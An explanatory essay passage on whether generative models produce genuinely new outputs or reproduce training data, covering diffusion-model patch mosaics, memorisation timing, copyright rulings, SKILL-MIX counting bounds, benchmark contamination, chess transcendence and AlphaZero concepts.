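They also shuffled the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same rearrangement for every face. A perfect method would do equally well on these, since it could undo the shuffle, remove the noise and shuffle the pixels again. The network did much worse. The shuffled faces contained the same information as the originals, so the network must have done worse because its inductive biases suited them less well.

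The agreement between networks is therefore partly evidence about the networks. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* reports earlier research which found that models built in different ways tend to produce similar pictures when trained on the same data, so the agreement is unlikely to be a quirk of one design. Agreement between different designs trained on separate sets would be better evidence than either result alone.

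### What two agreeing networks can both miss

Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, asked how much two models have to learn before they agree. They studied a simple generator that learns only how strongly each pair of pixels varies together, for which they could calculate the answer exactly. In their artificial data, one combination of pixels varied more than the rest, as the overall lighting might in photographs of faces. If the variance is 1 in every other direction and 1 + β in this one, two models trained on separate sets agree about the special direction only when

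$$\frac{\text{number of examples}}{\text{number of pixels}}>\frac{1}{\beta^2}.$$

If β is 0.5, the two models need more than four examples per pixel before their estimates of the most important direction become related. At four examples per pixel, the similarity between the models' outputs is already about 0.94 by Maillard and Goldt's formula. The similarity can be this high while the estimates are still unrelated because a single direction among thousands hardly affects it.

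In real photographs, broad patterns of light and dark are so strong that two models agree on them almost immediately. Maillard and Goldt corrected for this and found a similar separation in diffusion models trained on faces, and in the pictures that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. The outputs became more alike gradually, while agreement on the main hidden factor appeared suddenly once the training set reached a certain size. The exact theory covers only the simple generator, so the evidence for diffusion models comes from these measurements.

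Two networks can also produce matching images because they leave out the same things. If neither ever produced a face with a hat, their images could match perfectly even though both showed hats less often than people wear them.

### A formula made of patches

Kamb and Ganguli looked for restrictions that would stop a network from reaching the perfect solution, then calculated the best solution it could reach under them. They studied convolutional networks, which pass the same small filters over every part of a picture. Such a network is local, because its estimate for a pixel depends only on a limited area around that pixel. It is also equivariant, which means that if the input shifts, the output shifts with it, so the network has no direct information about where in the picture it is working.

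The best estimate under these two restrictions has nearly the same form as the formula that only copies. For the pixel at position *u*, leaving out a rescaling, it is

$$f(y)_u=\sum_p w_p\,p_{\text{centre}},\qquad w_p\propto \exp\!\big(-\lVert y_{\text{around }u}-p\rVert^2/2\sigma^2\big).$$

The sum now runs over patches *p* of the training pictures. In practice, it works like this:

1. Take a small square of the noisy picture, centred on the pixel.
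2. Compare it with every square of that size in every training picture, wherever it lies.
3. Give each training square a weight that falls rapidly with its distance from the noisy one.
4. Average the central pixels of the training squares, using these weights.
5. Do this for every pixel, move the picture a little towards the result, and repeat with less noise.

In the original formula, all the pixels use the same weights, so the whole output moves towards one training picture. Here each pixel has its own weights, so distant parts of the output can move towards different training pictures. The squares around neighbouring pixels overlap, which keeps those pixels consistent. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process settles, each pixel ends up equal to the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings. They call the result a patch mosaic.

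The simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. The original formula can produce only those two. With 3 × 3 patches, the new formula can produce any picture in which each pixel has the same colour as most of the square around it. This includes stripes two pixels wide, since at least six of the nine pixels in each square match the centre, but not stripes one pixel wide.

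They tested the formula on pictures of up to 32 × 32 pixels, giving it and a trained network the same 100 samples of starting noise. The table shows the median *r*², which measures how closely the pixels of the two resulting pictures match, where 1 is a perfect match. ResNets and U-Nets are common designs of convolutional network.

| Training pictures | Network | Patch formula | Formula that only copies |
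|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| Clothing | ResNet | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | ResNet | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Faces | ResNet | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | U-Net | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | U-Net with attention | 0.77 | 0.48 |

The last column is a useful baseline because pictures with plain backgrounds match fairly well whatever they show. The patch formula did much better than the baseline in every row. It also reproduced the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs and shirts with three arms. In the late stages of denoising, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so part of the picture can become a trouser leg without any information about how many legs are already there.

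### Where the formula falls short

The theory doesn't predict the size of the patches. Kamb and Ganguli chose a size for each stage of denoising by comparing the formula with the trained network, and found that the size shrank from a large part of the picture to 3 × 3 pixels. The formula therefore depends partly on the network it is supposed to predict, although a single number per stage can't contain much information about a particular picture.

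The assumption about position also fails in some cases. Many networks surround a picture with a border of zeros, which lets them detect where the edges are, so the best version of the formula matches edge patches only with edge patches. For a U-Net trained on faces, a version that took patches only from the same position scored higher still, at 0.90 against 0.85. Eyes and mouths are in nearly the same place in all these photographs, and a U-Net processes a large enough area of the picture to use that.

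The formula works least well for networks with attention, because attention lets distant parts of a picture affect each other directly. Its score falls to 0.77, and some of the network's pictures look little like the formula's. More often, the network seems to turn the formula's mosaic into a single coherent object. Theory also suggests that patches aren't enough. According to *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, denoising passes through a narrow stage in which any purely local method must fail.

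Researchers disagree about where locality comes from. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, attribute it to the training pictures rather than the network. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, summarises their evidence. The best method that uses only weighted sums of pixels is local on ordinary photographs but not on aligned faces, though nobody builds locality into it. Imperceptible changes to the training pictures also alter which pixels a network responds to. The survey reports that the most accurate formula so far combines the patch formula with this kind of locality.

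*Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (2026) argues that neither the data nor locality is a sufficient explanation. In its experiments, some local convolutional networks still copied their training pictures, and others produced only blurs. The two restrictions in the patch formula therefore don't guarantee good new pictures.

### Does a mosaic go beyond the training set?

A mosaic does not appear whole in the training set, although the formula takes every pixel from a training patch. When Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained networks on only 100 pictures of bedrooms, the outputs combined patches from those pictures. Kadkhodaie's group called this a type of memorisation, while Kamb and Ganguli call the mixing of patches creativity.

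The size and frequency of the patches help reconcile the two descriptions. A recognisable lamp from one bedroom is a copy of part of one picture, whereas a patch of smooth skin three pixels wide occurs in thousands of faces, so using it does not copy any one of them.

The match between the formula and the networks doesn't show that the networks store patches. To draw a CIFAR-10 frog, the formula compares the area around each pixel with about five million patches from 5,000 photographs at every step. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, describe the formula as simple in concept but complicated in practice for this reason. A convolutional network gets nearly the same result by applying a fixed set of filters. As with Domingos's formula, a sum over stored examples can predict a network's output without describing how the network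 computes it.

A mosaic adds nothing to its patches except their arrangement. That arrangement comes partly from the requirement that neighbouring patches fit together and partly from the starting noise, which determines which of the many possible mosaics appears. Noise contains no knowledge of the world, so a picture can be entirely new without showing that the model has learned anything beyond its patches. A picture of trousers with three legs, for example, can be as new as a picture of a convincing face. Pictures that are consistently right about something no small patch contains, such as the number of legs, would be better evidence. The best candidates are the coherent objects drawn by networks with attention, which are also what the patch formula explains least well.

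### When copying begins

Whether a diffusion model copies its training pictures or makes new ones depends on how long it trains, as well as on the size of its training set. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on small greyscale photographs of celebrities. They counted a generated face as a copy if it was at least three times closer to one training photograph than to any other. A network with four million weights made good faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of its training set. Copies began to appear after roughly 300 steps per photograph in the set.

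By these figures, a network trained on 1,000 photographs makes good new faces from step 100,000 to step 300,000, and one trained on 10,000 does so until step 3 million. With fewer than about 330 photographs, copying starts before the faces are good. The delay before copying was still proportional to the size of the set when every step used all the photographs, so it doesn't happen only because the network sees each photograph less often. Bonnaire and colleagues argue that it happens because networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and the perfect solution is very jagged when little noise is left.

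If the training set is large enough for the size of the network, they expect the network never to copy, however long it trains, because it can't represent such a jagged solution. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) likewise reports that larger networks need more training pictures before they stop copying. In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025), Buchanan, Pai and colleagues predicted the network size at which copying takes over for simplified data. They did this by comparing the training error of a model that copies with that of one that generalises.

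Marion and Wu confirmed on CIFAR-10 that the time before copying grows in proportion to the number of training pictures. They also found that larger networks started copying sooner but made better pictures before that point, so the ratio of network size to data doesn't explain everything. Picture quality fell partway through training and then recovered, for reasons they could not identify. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that generalisation also comes before copying in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and in diffusion models that write text.

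These results suggest a limit to the experiment with separate sets. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained their networks for 1,000 passes through the photographs. If the networks were large enough to memorise 100,000 faces, much longer training would make each one copy its own set, and the agreement would disappear. The agreement may therefore hold only during one stage of training. Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that training stops too early for practical models to copy most of their data. They think the more important open question is what the models learn before then.

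A model that usually makes new pictures can still have memorised some of its training set. Bonnaire and colleagues note that other researchers have got the image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL·E to reproduce some of their training pictures.

### Copies in court

Whether a model contains copies also matters in copyright law, and two courts ruled on this in November 2025. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, heard by the High Court in London, the picture agency Getty had dropped its claim about the training of Stable Diffusion because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" which Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge rejected this because the model did not store or reproduce Getty's pictures and never had. She described its weights as the product of patterns and features learned in training. In December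 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

A regional court in Munich reached the opposite result in *GEMA v OpenAI*, which concerned the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI argued that its language models do not store particular training texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. But ChatGPT produced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple prompts. The court decided that the models had memorised the lyrics and that holding them in the weights counted as reproduction. OpenAI could appeal, so the ruling was not final.

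The courts applied different laws to different evidence. Getty had not claimed that Stable Diffusion's weights contained copies of its pictures, while GEMA could show the court the lyrics that ChatGPT had produced.

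## Counting arguments about what could have been stored

Some people use arithmetic to argue that a model goes beyond its examples, which doesn't require looking inside the model or changing its training data. If the training text can't have contained most of the model's answers, or if the model is too small to have stored them, then it can't have copied them.

People who make this argument usually direct it against the charge that language models are "stochastic parrots". *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using the probabilities of different combinations "but without any reference to meaning".

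That description combines a claim about where a model's sentences come from with a separate claim about meaning. Bender and colleagues argued that training text gives a model only the form of language, and that no intention to communicate lies behind its output. In their view, readers supply the meaning because they are used to text written by people. Counting can't refute the claim about meaning, since a sentence can be new and still mean nothing to the system that produced it. It can test the claim that a model stitches its sentences together from training text, but only if the pieces are long enough to hold a whole answer, because a model that stitched short phrases together would produce new sentences all the time.

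### A test built from combinations

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes a test whose answers were unlikely to be in any training text. The test randomly picks *k* skills from a list of 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and one topic from a list of 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. The model must then write a short text on the topic that shows all the skills. The prompt defines each skill and gives an example. The text can have at most *k* − 1 sentences, so the model can't give each skill its own sentence.

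In one example, GPT-4 had to combine four skills in a short text about duelling. Its duellist calls the fight a "dance with steel" (metaphor) and his victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground" (everyday physics). He argues that he is nimble because most renowned duellists are (statistical syllogism), and that only uneven ground could make him lose (self-serving bias). GPT-4 first wrote one sentence more than allowed, but corrected this when asked to check its answer.

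With five skills, there are about 7.9 billion possible questions. To estimate how many of these combinations a training text might contain, let *p*ₛ be the average share of passages that show a given skill, *p*ₜ the average share that are about a given topic, and *L* the number of passages. If skills and topics occur independently, the expected number of passages with a particular combination is

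$$B = p_s^{\,k}\,p_t\,L.$$

When *B* is less than 1, the training text can contain at most a share *B* of all the combinations, because each one needs at least one passage. Suppose the model succeeds on a share α of the combinations. In the worst case, these include every combination in the training text. Even then, at least 1 − *B*/α of its correct answers use a new combination, which is more than a third when

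$$\alpha > \tfrac{3}{2}\,B.$$

Yu and colleagues estimated these quantities from RedPajama, a public collection of text with 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). They left out 17 skills that appeared in at least 5% of passages. For the rest, they put *p*ₛ at no more than 0.0144, *p*ₜ at no more than 0.0022 and *L* at no more than 50 billion. For five skills, this gives

$$B = 0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times (5\times 10^{10}) \approx 0.068,$$

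so a model needs a score above 10.2%. For six skills, *B* is about 0.001 and the threshold is only 0.15%. For four skills, the average combination would occur nearly five times, so no score could show that any answer was new.

The table gives the share of questions on which GPT-4 got full marks in at least one of three attempts. The thresholds apply only to the third row, because the estimates leave out the common skills.

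| Scoring | Five skills | Six skills |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 36% | 29% |
| No credit for a skill if the answer names it | 24% | 19% |
| The same, without the 17 common skills | 12% | 8% |
| Threshold | 10.2% | 0.15% |

By this calculation, at least 43% of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers and almost 99% of its correct six-skill answers used new combinations. Under the strictest scoring, none of the nine other models in the study got full marks on any answer that required four or more skills. Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had gone beyond "stochastic parrot" behaviour, by which they meant that it used combinations of skills and topic it had not seen in training. This is narrower than what Bender and colleagues had in mind.

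### How far to trust the bound

The five-skill result depends on very few answers. A random choice of five skills avoids all 17 common ones about 39% of the time. If Yu and colleagues rescored their original 100 questions, as their description suggests, about 39 remained, and GPT-4 got about five of them right. With two fewer correct answers, GPT-4 would have fallen below the threshold. The six-skill result would depend on only two or three correct answers, although one would have been enough.

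The bound also assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. Rhetorical skills probably cluster in speeches and textbooks. If the skills occurred only in five sixths of the text, any two would occur together 20% more often than the formula predicts, which would be easy to miss. Any five would occur together about twice as often as predicted, which would raise the threshold to 21%, well above GPT-4's score. The six-skill result would fail only if the skills occurred in less than half of the text.

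Two other assumptions make the thresholds too low. Yu and colleagues measured the frequencies in passages of three sentences, but allowed four sentences for five skills and five sentences for six skills. If the frequencies rise in proportion to length, the thresholds become 57% and 5.3%. GPT-4 judged which passages showed a skill, and if it missed a quarter of the real cases, five-skill combinations are about four times as common as the formula predicts.

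Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much text GPT-4 trained on, and a given score is weaker evidence when the training set is larger. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) recalculated *B* for two trillion tokens and got 11% for five skills, just below GPT-4's score of 12%. For the 15 trillion tokens used to train some later models, *B* would be about 85%, so even a perfect score could not show that a third of the answers were new. For six skills, the threshold for showing this would still be only 1.8%.

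GPT-4 also graded its own answers. Its standard score on five skills was 36% when it did the grading and 63% when Llama 2 did. Yu and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 favoured other Llama models, and that the GPT models had a similar but smaller bias. In a small trial, five human graders disagreed with each other about as much as their average disagreed with GPT-4. The human graders were stricter than the models about whether a text made sense.

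The six-skill result, unlike the five-skill result, is therefore reasonable evidence that GPT-4 wrote some combinations of skills that were not in its training text. At most, it shows that GPT-4 used known skills in new combinations. It does not show that GPT-4 learned a new skill, because every skill on the list has a Wikipedia entry or listing and the prompt explains each one again.

### Teaching models to combine skills

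Zhao and colleagues got better evidence by controlling part of the training data. They used GPT-4 to write 13,957 short texts with one, two or three skills, and trained two small models on them. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. Other skills, such as logic and everyday physics, appeared only on their own. The table shows how often the models got full marks for combining these other skills.

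| Model | Three skills, before | Three skills, after | Four skills, before | Four skills, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 4% | 37% | 1% | 9% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 8% | 49% | 1% | 26% |

Training only on texts with one skill raised the three-skill scores to just 5% and 20%, so most of the improvement came from seeing combinations. The improvement was also large when Claude 3 Opus, a model from a different company, regraded the Llama answers, so it was probably not just the result of GPT-4 favouring its own style. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the models had learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills.

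The extra training never showed these skills together, so the models can't have copied such combinations from it. But their original training text may have contained some of them, which is the possibility the counting argument was meant to rule out. Even after training on about 1,000 more texts with four skills, neither model passed the 11% mark for five skills, except on the skills it had been trained to combine.

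GPT-4 is now several generations old. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) describes a more recent use of Skill-Mix, with GPT-5 as the grader, to test whether a small Llama model could combine two forms of argument that it had learned separately. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026) compares a model's accuracy on a skill alone with its accuracy when a longer task also requires other skills. All eight commercial models did worse on the longer tasks, by 4% to 10%, although the drop was small for the largest ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. This test does not include an estimate of what was in the training data.

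### Too small to hold the text

The other counting argument compares the size of the model with the size of its training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. The parameters take up about 32 gigabytes, while the 15 trillion tokens of training text take up about 7 terabytes, over 200 times as much.

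File size is a poor guide to how much a model can memorise, because training may not use all the digits of each parameter. Morris and colleagues measured this by training small models on random strings of 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. There is no pattern in such strings, so a model can beat guessing only by memorising them. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token contains 11 bits of information and each string contains 704. If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of one half, someone with the model needs only one more bit to identify it, so the model has supplied the other ten. For *N* strings of *S* tokens and a vocabulary of size *V*, the total is

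$$\text{bits memorised} = NS\log_2 V-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{1}{q(x_i)},$$

where *q*(*x*ᵢ) is the probability that the trained model gives to string *i*.

The models memorised small sets of strings completely. With larger sets, the total amount memorised stopped rising, and this plateau was the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. Across the models, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 binary digits raised this figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

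The figure depends on the method. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of two bits per parameter for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits for another family of small transformers. A better training method might store more, but a parameter with 16 binary digits can't hold more than 16 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model with 8 billion parameters would have one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text. Even at 16 bits, it would have only one for every 117, so it clearly can't have stored all of that text.

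At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could still hold 3.6 gigabytes, or about 18,000 novels if each takes 200 kilobytes when compressed. Storing a test of 1,000 questions, with 1,000 bits of information in each, would take less than 0.004% of that space. So the model's size shows that it did not memorise all of its training text, but it could still have memorised the answer to a particular question.

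### Compression without a concept

A model that can't store all its training text may still store a version with details missing, as a JPEG file does with a photograph. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* mentions the writer Ted Chiang's description of language models as a "blurry JPEG of the web".

Lossy compression doesn't require a rule or a concept. A system could meet the size limit by keeping one document in every 2,000 and deleting the rest. Similarly, someone with a temperature reading for every minute of a year could keep only the twelve monthly averages. The averages give a fair estimate for a minute missing from the record, but they don't explain why summers are warm.

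Limited capacity is more informative when the model also does well on new text, because it must then have kept something that many texts share. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web pages, performance on new text began to improve only once the training set was too large to memorise. They mention the theory that such a model has to save space by sharing information between examples. The shared information might be grammar or arithmetic, but it could also be common phrases and word frequencies. These are all properties of the training text as a whole, so a model that keeps them need not have gone beyond what its data implied.

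The same experiments showed that people can also be too quick to infer storage. Morris and colleagues gave their models the first half of a passage and checked whether the models continued it word for word. With large training sets, they did so about as often for new passages as for training passages, so they were completing predictable text rather than recalling it. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* describes a model that reproduced a sequence exactly, although an earlier version could already do so before being trained on it.

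### How test questions get into training data

A model has plenty of room to store the answers to a test, so researchers have to check whether its training data contained them, a problem they call contamination. Questions can get in through web pages that quote them, public datasets that include test material, or artificial training examples based on test questions. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), even tests with restricted access can leak indirectly, for example when one model learns from another's output. The paper cites OpenAI's 2020 check of GPT-3, which flagged more than 90% of the questions in some tests as possibly contaminated.

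The usual check for contamination looks for matching runs of words. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes searching all the training data for any eight consecutive tokens that also appear in a test question. Rare phrases count for more than common ones, and short questions need a closer match. The search found little contamination, but the report acknowledges that this method can't find paraphrases or translations. The check in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) adds a language model that judges whether similar items are copies, paraphrases, or examples that reveal the answer or the method. It flagged about 3% of the pairs it examined as severe contamination.

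Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, but they can sometimes tell from the model's behaviour that the data included a particular test. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a method based on the order of the test's questions. A model that wasn't trained on the test should assign the published order a higher probability than a random order only by luck. The chance that such a model would assign the published order a higher probability than all of 99 random shuffles is one in 100.

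Finding contamination doesn't show how much it affected a score. The same paper cites Magar and Schwartz's finding that a model can memorise a test question without using it to answer. In *IronLLM* (2026), a small model's scores on most tests hardly changed after a search for both matching phrases and similar meanings. But small changes of wording don't prevent memorisation. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a model memorised repeated passages almost as well when four tokens differed between the copies.

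In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish their data, for "semantic duplicates" of benchmark problems, which pose essentially the same problem in different words. They found at least one for every task in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems they checked from CodeForces, a programming competition site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. The data also contained exact copies of about half of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic, an error that the developers have since corrected.

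To measure the effect, they trained Olmo 3 on copies of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories, and tested it on both halves. They used TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles, for comparison.

| Extra training | Puzzles with copies in training | Other MuSR puzzles | TrueDetective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% (whole set) | 66% (whole set) | 28% |
| Exact copies | 88% | 87% | 28% |
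| Rewritten versions | 86% | 86% | 29% |

Olmo 3 improved as much on puzzles with no copies in its training data as on those with copies, so it had not just memorised answers. Training on texts that were similar to the puzzles but not duplicates had little effect. Spiesberger and colleagues call the improvement "shallow generalization" because it did not carry over to TrueDetective, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective from the start, so that comparison is weak. The training examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, which may have taught Olmo 3 a useful method. Training on rewritten puzzles did not help with ZebraLogic, but training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised the score on a different programming test from 55% to 67%.

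In a more realistic experiment, they mixed rewritten copies of the MuSR puzzles with ordinary training examples, using four copies of each puzzle per 10,000 examples. On puzzles that had no copies in the training data, three models then scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models trained on clean data. A test can therefore overstate a model's general ability even if its questions are new to the model.

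### When is a question unseen?

A test might include the question "A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. When does it arrive?" The training data might contain the same question with different punctuation, a French translation, a version about a film, a version with other numbers, or a lesson on adding minutes to a time. A search for matching words finds only the closest of these. Most people would call the translation a leak and the lesson ordinary teaching, but it is not obvious which of the cases in between count as leaks.

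Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. This includes examples of a more general problem, so the lesson might count too. The definition is useful for finding hidden help, but at its widest it counts successful teaching as contamination, and a sceptic could use it to dismiss almost any correct answer. Someone who counted only exact matches would make the opposite mistake by treating a translated question as new.

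It is better to ask how the model would have answered if certain documents had been left out of its training data. If the model fails once every document that shares a phrase with the question is removed, it probably relied on a copy. If it fails only after the removal of everything that teaches the same method, it was generalising from other examples. The Othello researchers did something similar when they removed every game that began on C5. Retraining the largest models for each question would cost far too much, but testers can instead use problems that nobody had solved when the developers collected the training data, such as open questions in mathematics.

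## Chess models and proofs that go beyond human examples

An answer can also be missing from the training data because it is better than anything there. A chess program that beats every player it learned from is not just reproducing one of them, and a model that proves an open theorem had no correct proof to copy. Such results don't necessarily mean that the model has discovered a new concept, because a model can reach them in several ways. The simplest is close to taking a vote among the human examples.

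### Stronger than the players it learned from

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on chess games from the website Lichess to predict the next move from the moves so far. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to a certain limit, and did not give it the rules of chess or the players' ratings. They then rated each model over 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

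The model trained on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. By the standard formula for chess ratings, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000. The models played this well only at a very low sampling temperature, which made them nearly always play the move to which they gave the highest probability.

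Suppose ten chess players reach the same position. Four find the best move, and the other six make six different mistakes. A model that copies their choices in the same proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, which matches the players' average. A model that always plays the most common choice finds it every time, because four players chose the best move and only one chose each mistake. If the most common choice is the best move in every position, the model plays perfectly, even if each of the ten players is wrong more often than right.

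A model can outplay the person it learned from, even if all its training games come from that one person. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves, chooses at random 90% of the time and plays the best move the other 10%. The best move then turns up 13% of the time and each of the others 3% of the time. With enough games, a model can learn these proportions and play the best move every time by choosing the most common one. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They also prove that a model that chooses moves in the original proportions can't beat the best player in its data, because its results are an average of the players' results.

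The vote fails when players make the same mistake. If the six weaker players in the example all choose the same bad move, that move wins by six votes to four. Something like this may explain why the model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play above 1500. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. They also found that players' choices in the same position varied less in the games with higher rating limits.

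This evidence is fairly thin because it compares only three sets of games, and the measure covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game. Networks of this size may also be unable to play much better than 1500 from a list of moves, however varied the games are, since two models with different limits both ended up near that rating.

The evidence that the models were removing errors is stronger. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%, and most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. We would expect this if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder.

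In a real training set, most positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once, so a network can't count votes for the exact position and has to combine the choices players made in positions it treats as similar, much as an exemplar model would. Judging similarity takes some knowledge of chess, which the voting explanation doesn't specify, but the players may have had that knowledge too. The stronger play was implicit in their games, just as the average was implicit in the dot patterns. Zhang and colleagues state that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

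### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess without human games. It started with only the rules and played against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses this output to look ahead. The program then uses the results of its games to improve the network. AlphaZero became much stronger than any human player.

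AlphaZero can't have copied its ideas from human games, since it wasn't trained on any. But the ideas are still implied by the rules of chess, which it was given, because the rules determine which moves are best, even though no computer could work them all out. Its strength might also come from calculating further ahead than people can, rather than from any concept that people lack.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for such concepts inside the network. They started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different best moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search selected with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a concept vector, a list of weights that gives the network's activity a higher score along the selected line than along the others. They favoured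 vectors with few non-zero weights, so that each vector would capture as little as possible beyond the difference between the lines.

To find the useful vectors, Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions that illustrated a concept. They trained this earlier version, the student, on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They scored the student on the move its network rated best, without a search, so what it learned was in its weights.

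To check whether the remaining concepts were new to people, they recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from games by top human players. They kept a concept only if its vector was easier to rebuild from the activity on AlphaZero's games. This filter removed another 27.1%. The test can show that an idea is less typical of human games, but not that no human player knows it.

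Schut and colleagues also tested whether concept vectors affect AlphaZero's play. When they strengthened the vector for a strategic theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. People had already labelled these themes, so the result supports the method but not any particular new concept.

### Lessons for grandmasters

Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to learn the concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The scores below are numbers of puzzles, converted from the percentages that Schut and colleagues report.

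| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. A rise this large would be unlikely by luck alone if both sets of puzzles were equally difficult, but Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may have varied. They also don't describe a comparison group that studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts or just learned to expect moves that break the usual principles. They did make this comparison for the student network, so the evidence that a network can learn the concepts is stronger than the evidence that people can.

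One of the puzzles shows what may have been new. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, where Black would want to chase it away with a pawn, and only then moved it to the natural one. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king, which later allowed White to give up the queen for two less valuable pieces. Human players already know how to provoke a pawn advance. Schut and colleagues think the new element may be the planned queen sacrifice, which brings a lasting advantage instead of an immediate win.

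Schut and colleagues describe many of AlphaZero's concepts as familiar ideas that it combined or applied where a person would not. AlphaZero was never taught the rules of thumb that influence which ideas human players consider, such as moving the king to safety early. They count a new way of reasoning with existing knowledge as "super-human knowledge", so their claim is weaker than the phrase suggests.

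### Open problems that already had solutions

Mathematics seems to offer a simpler test because a model can't copy a proof that doesn't exist, though it can be hard to know whether one does. In October 2025, OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that "have all been open for decades". In fact, GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers.

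eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* traces how the mistake developed. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had first praised the model as "superhuman at literature search", because it had found a 20-year-old solution to one of the problems. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that it had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Weil turned this into a claim that they were unsolved. The list was a website run by Thomas Bloom, who explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

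Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, complained that the model had just taken its answers from the internet. If so, a check for contamination of the training data could have missed the problem, because a model with internet access can copy answers during the test even if they were not in its training data.

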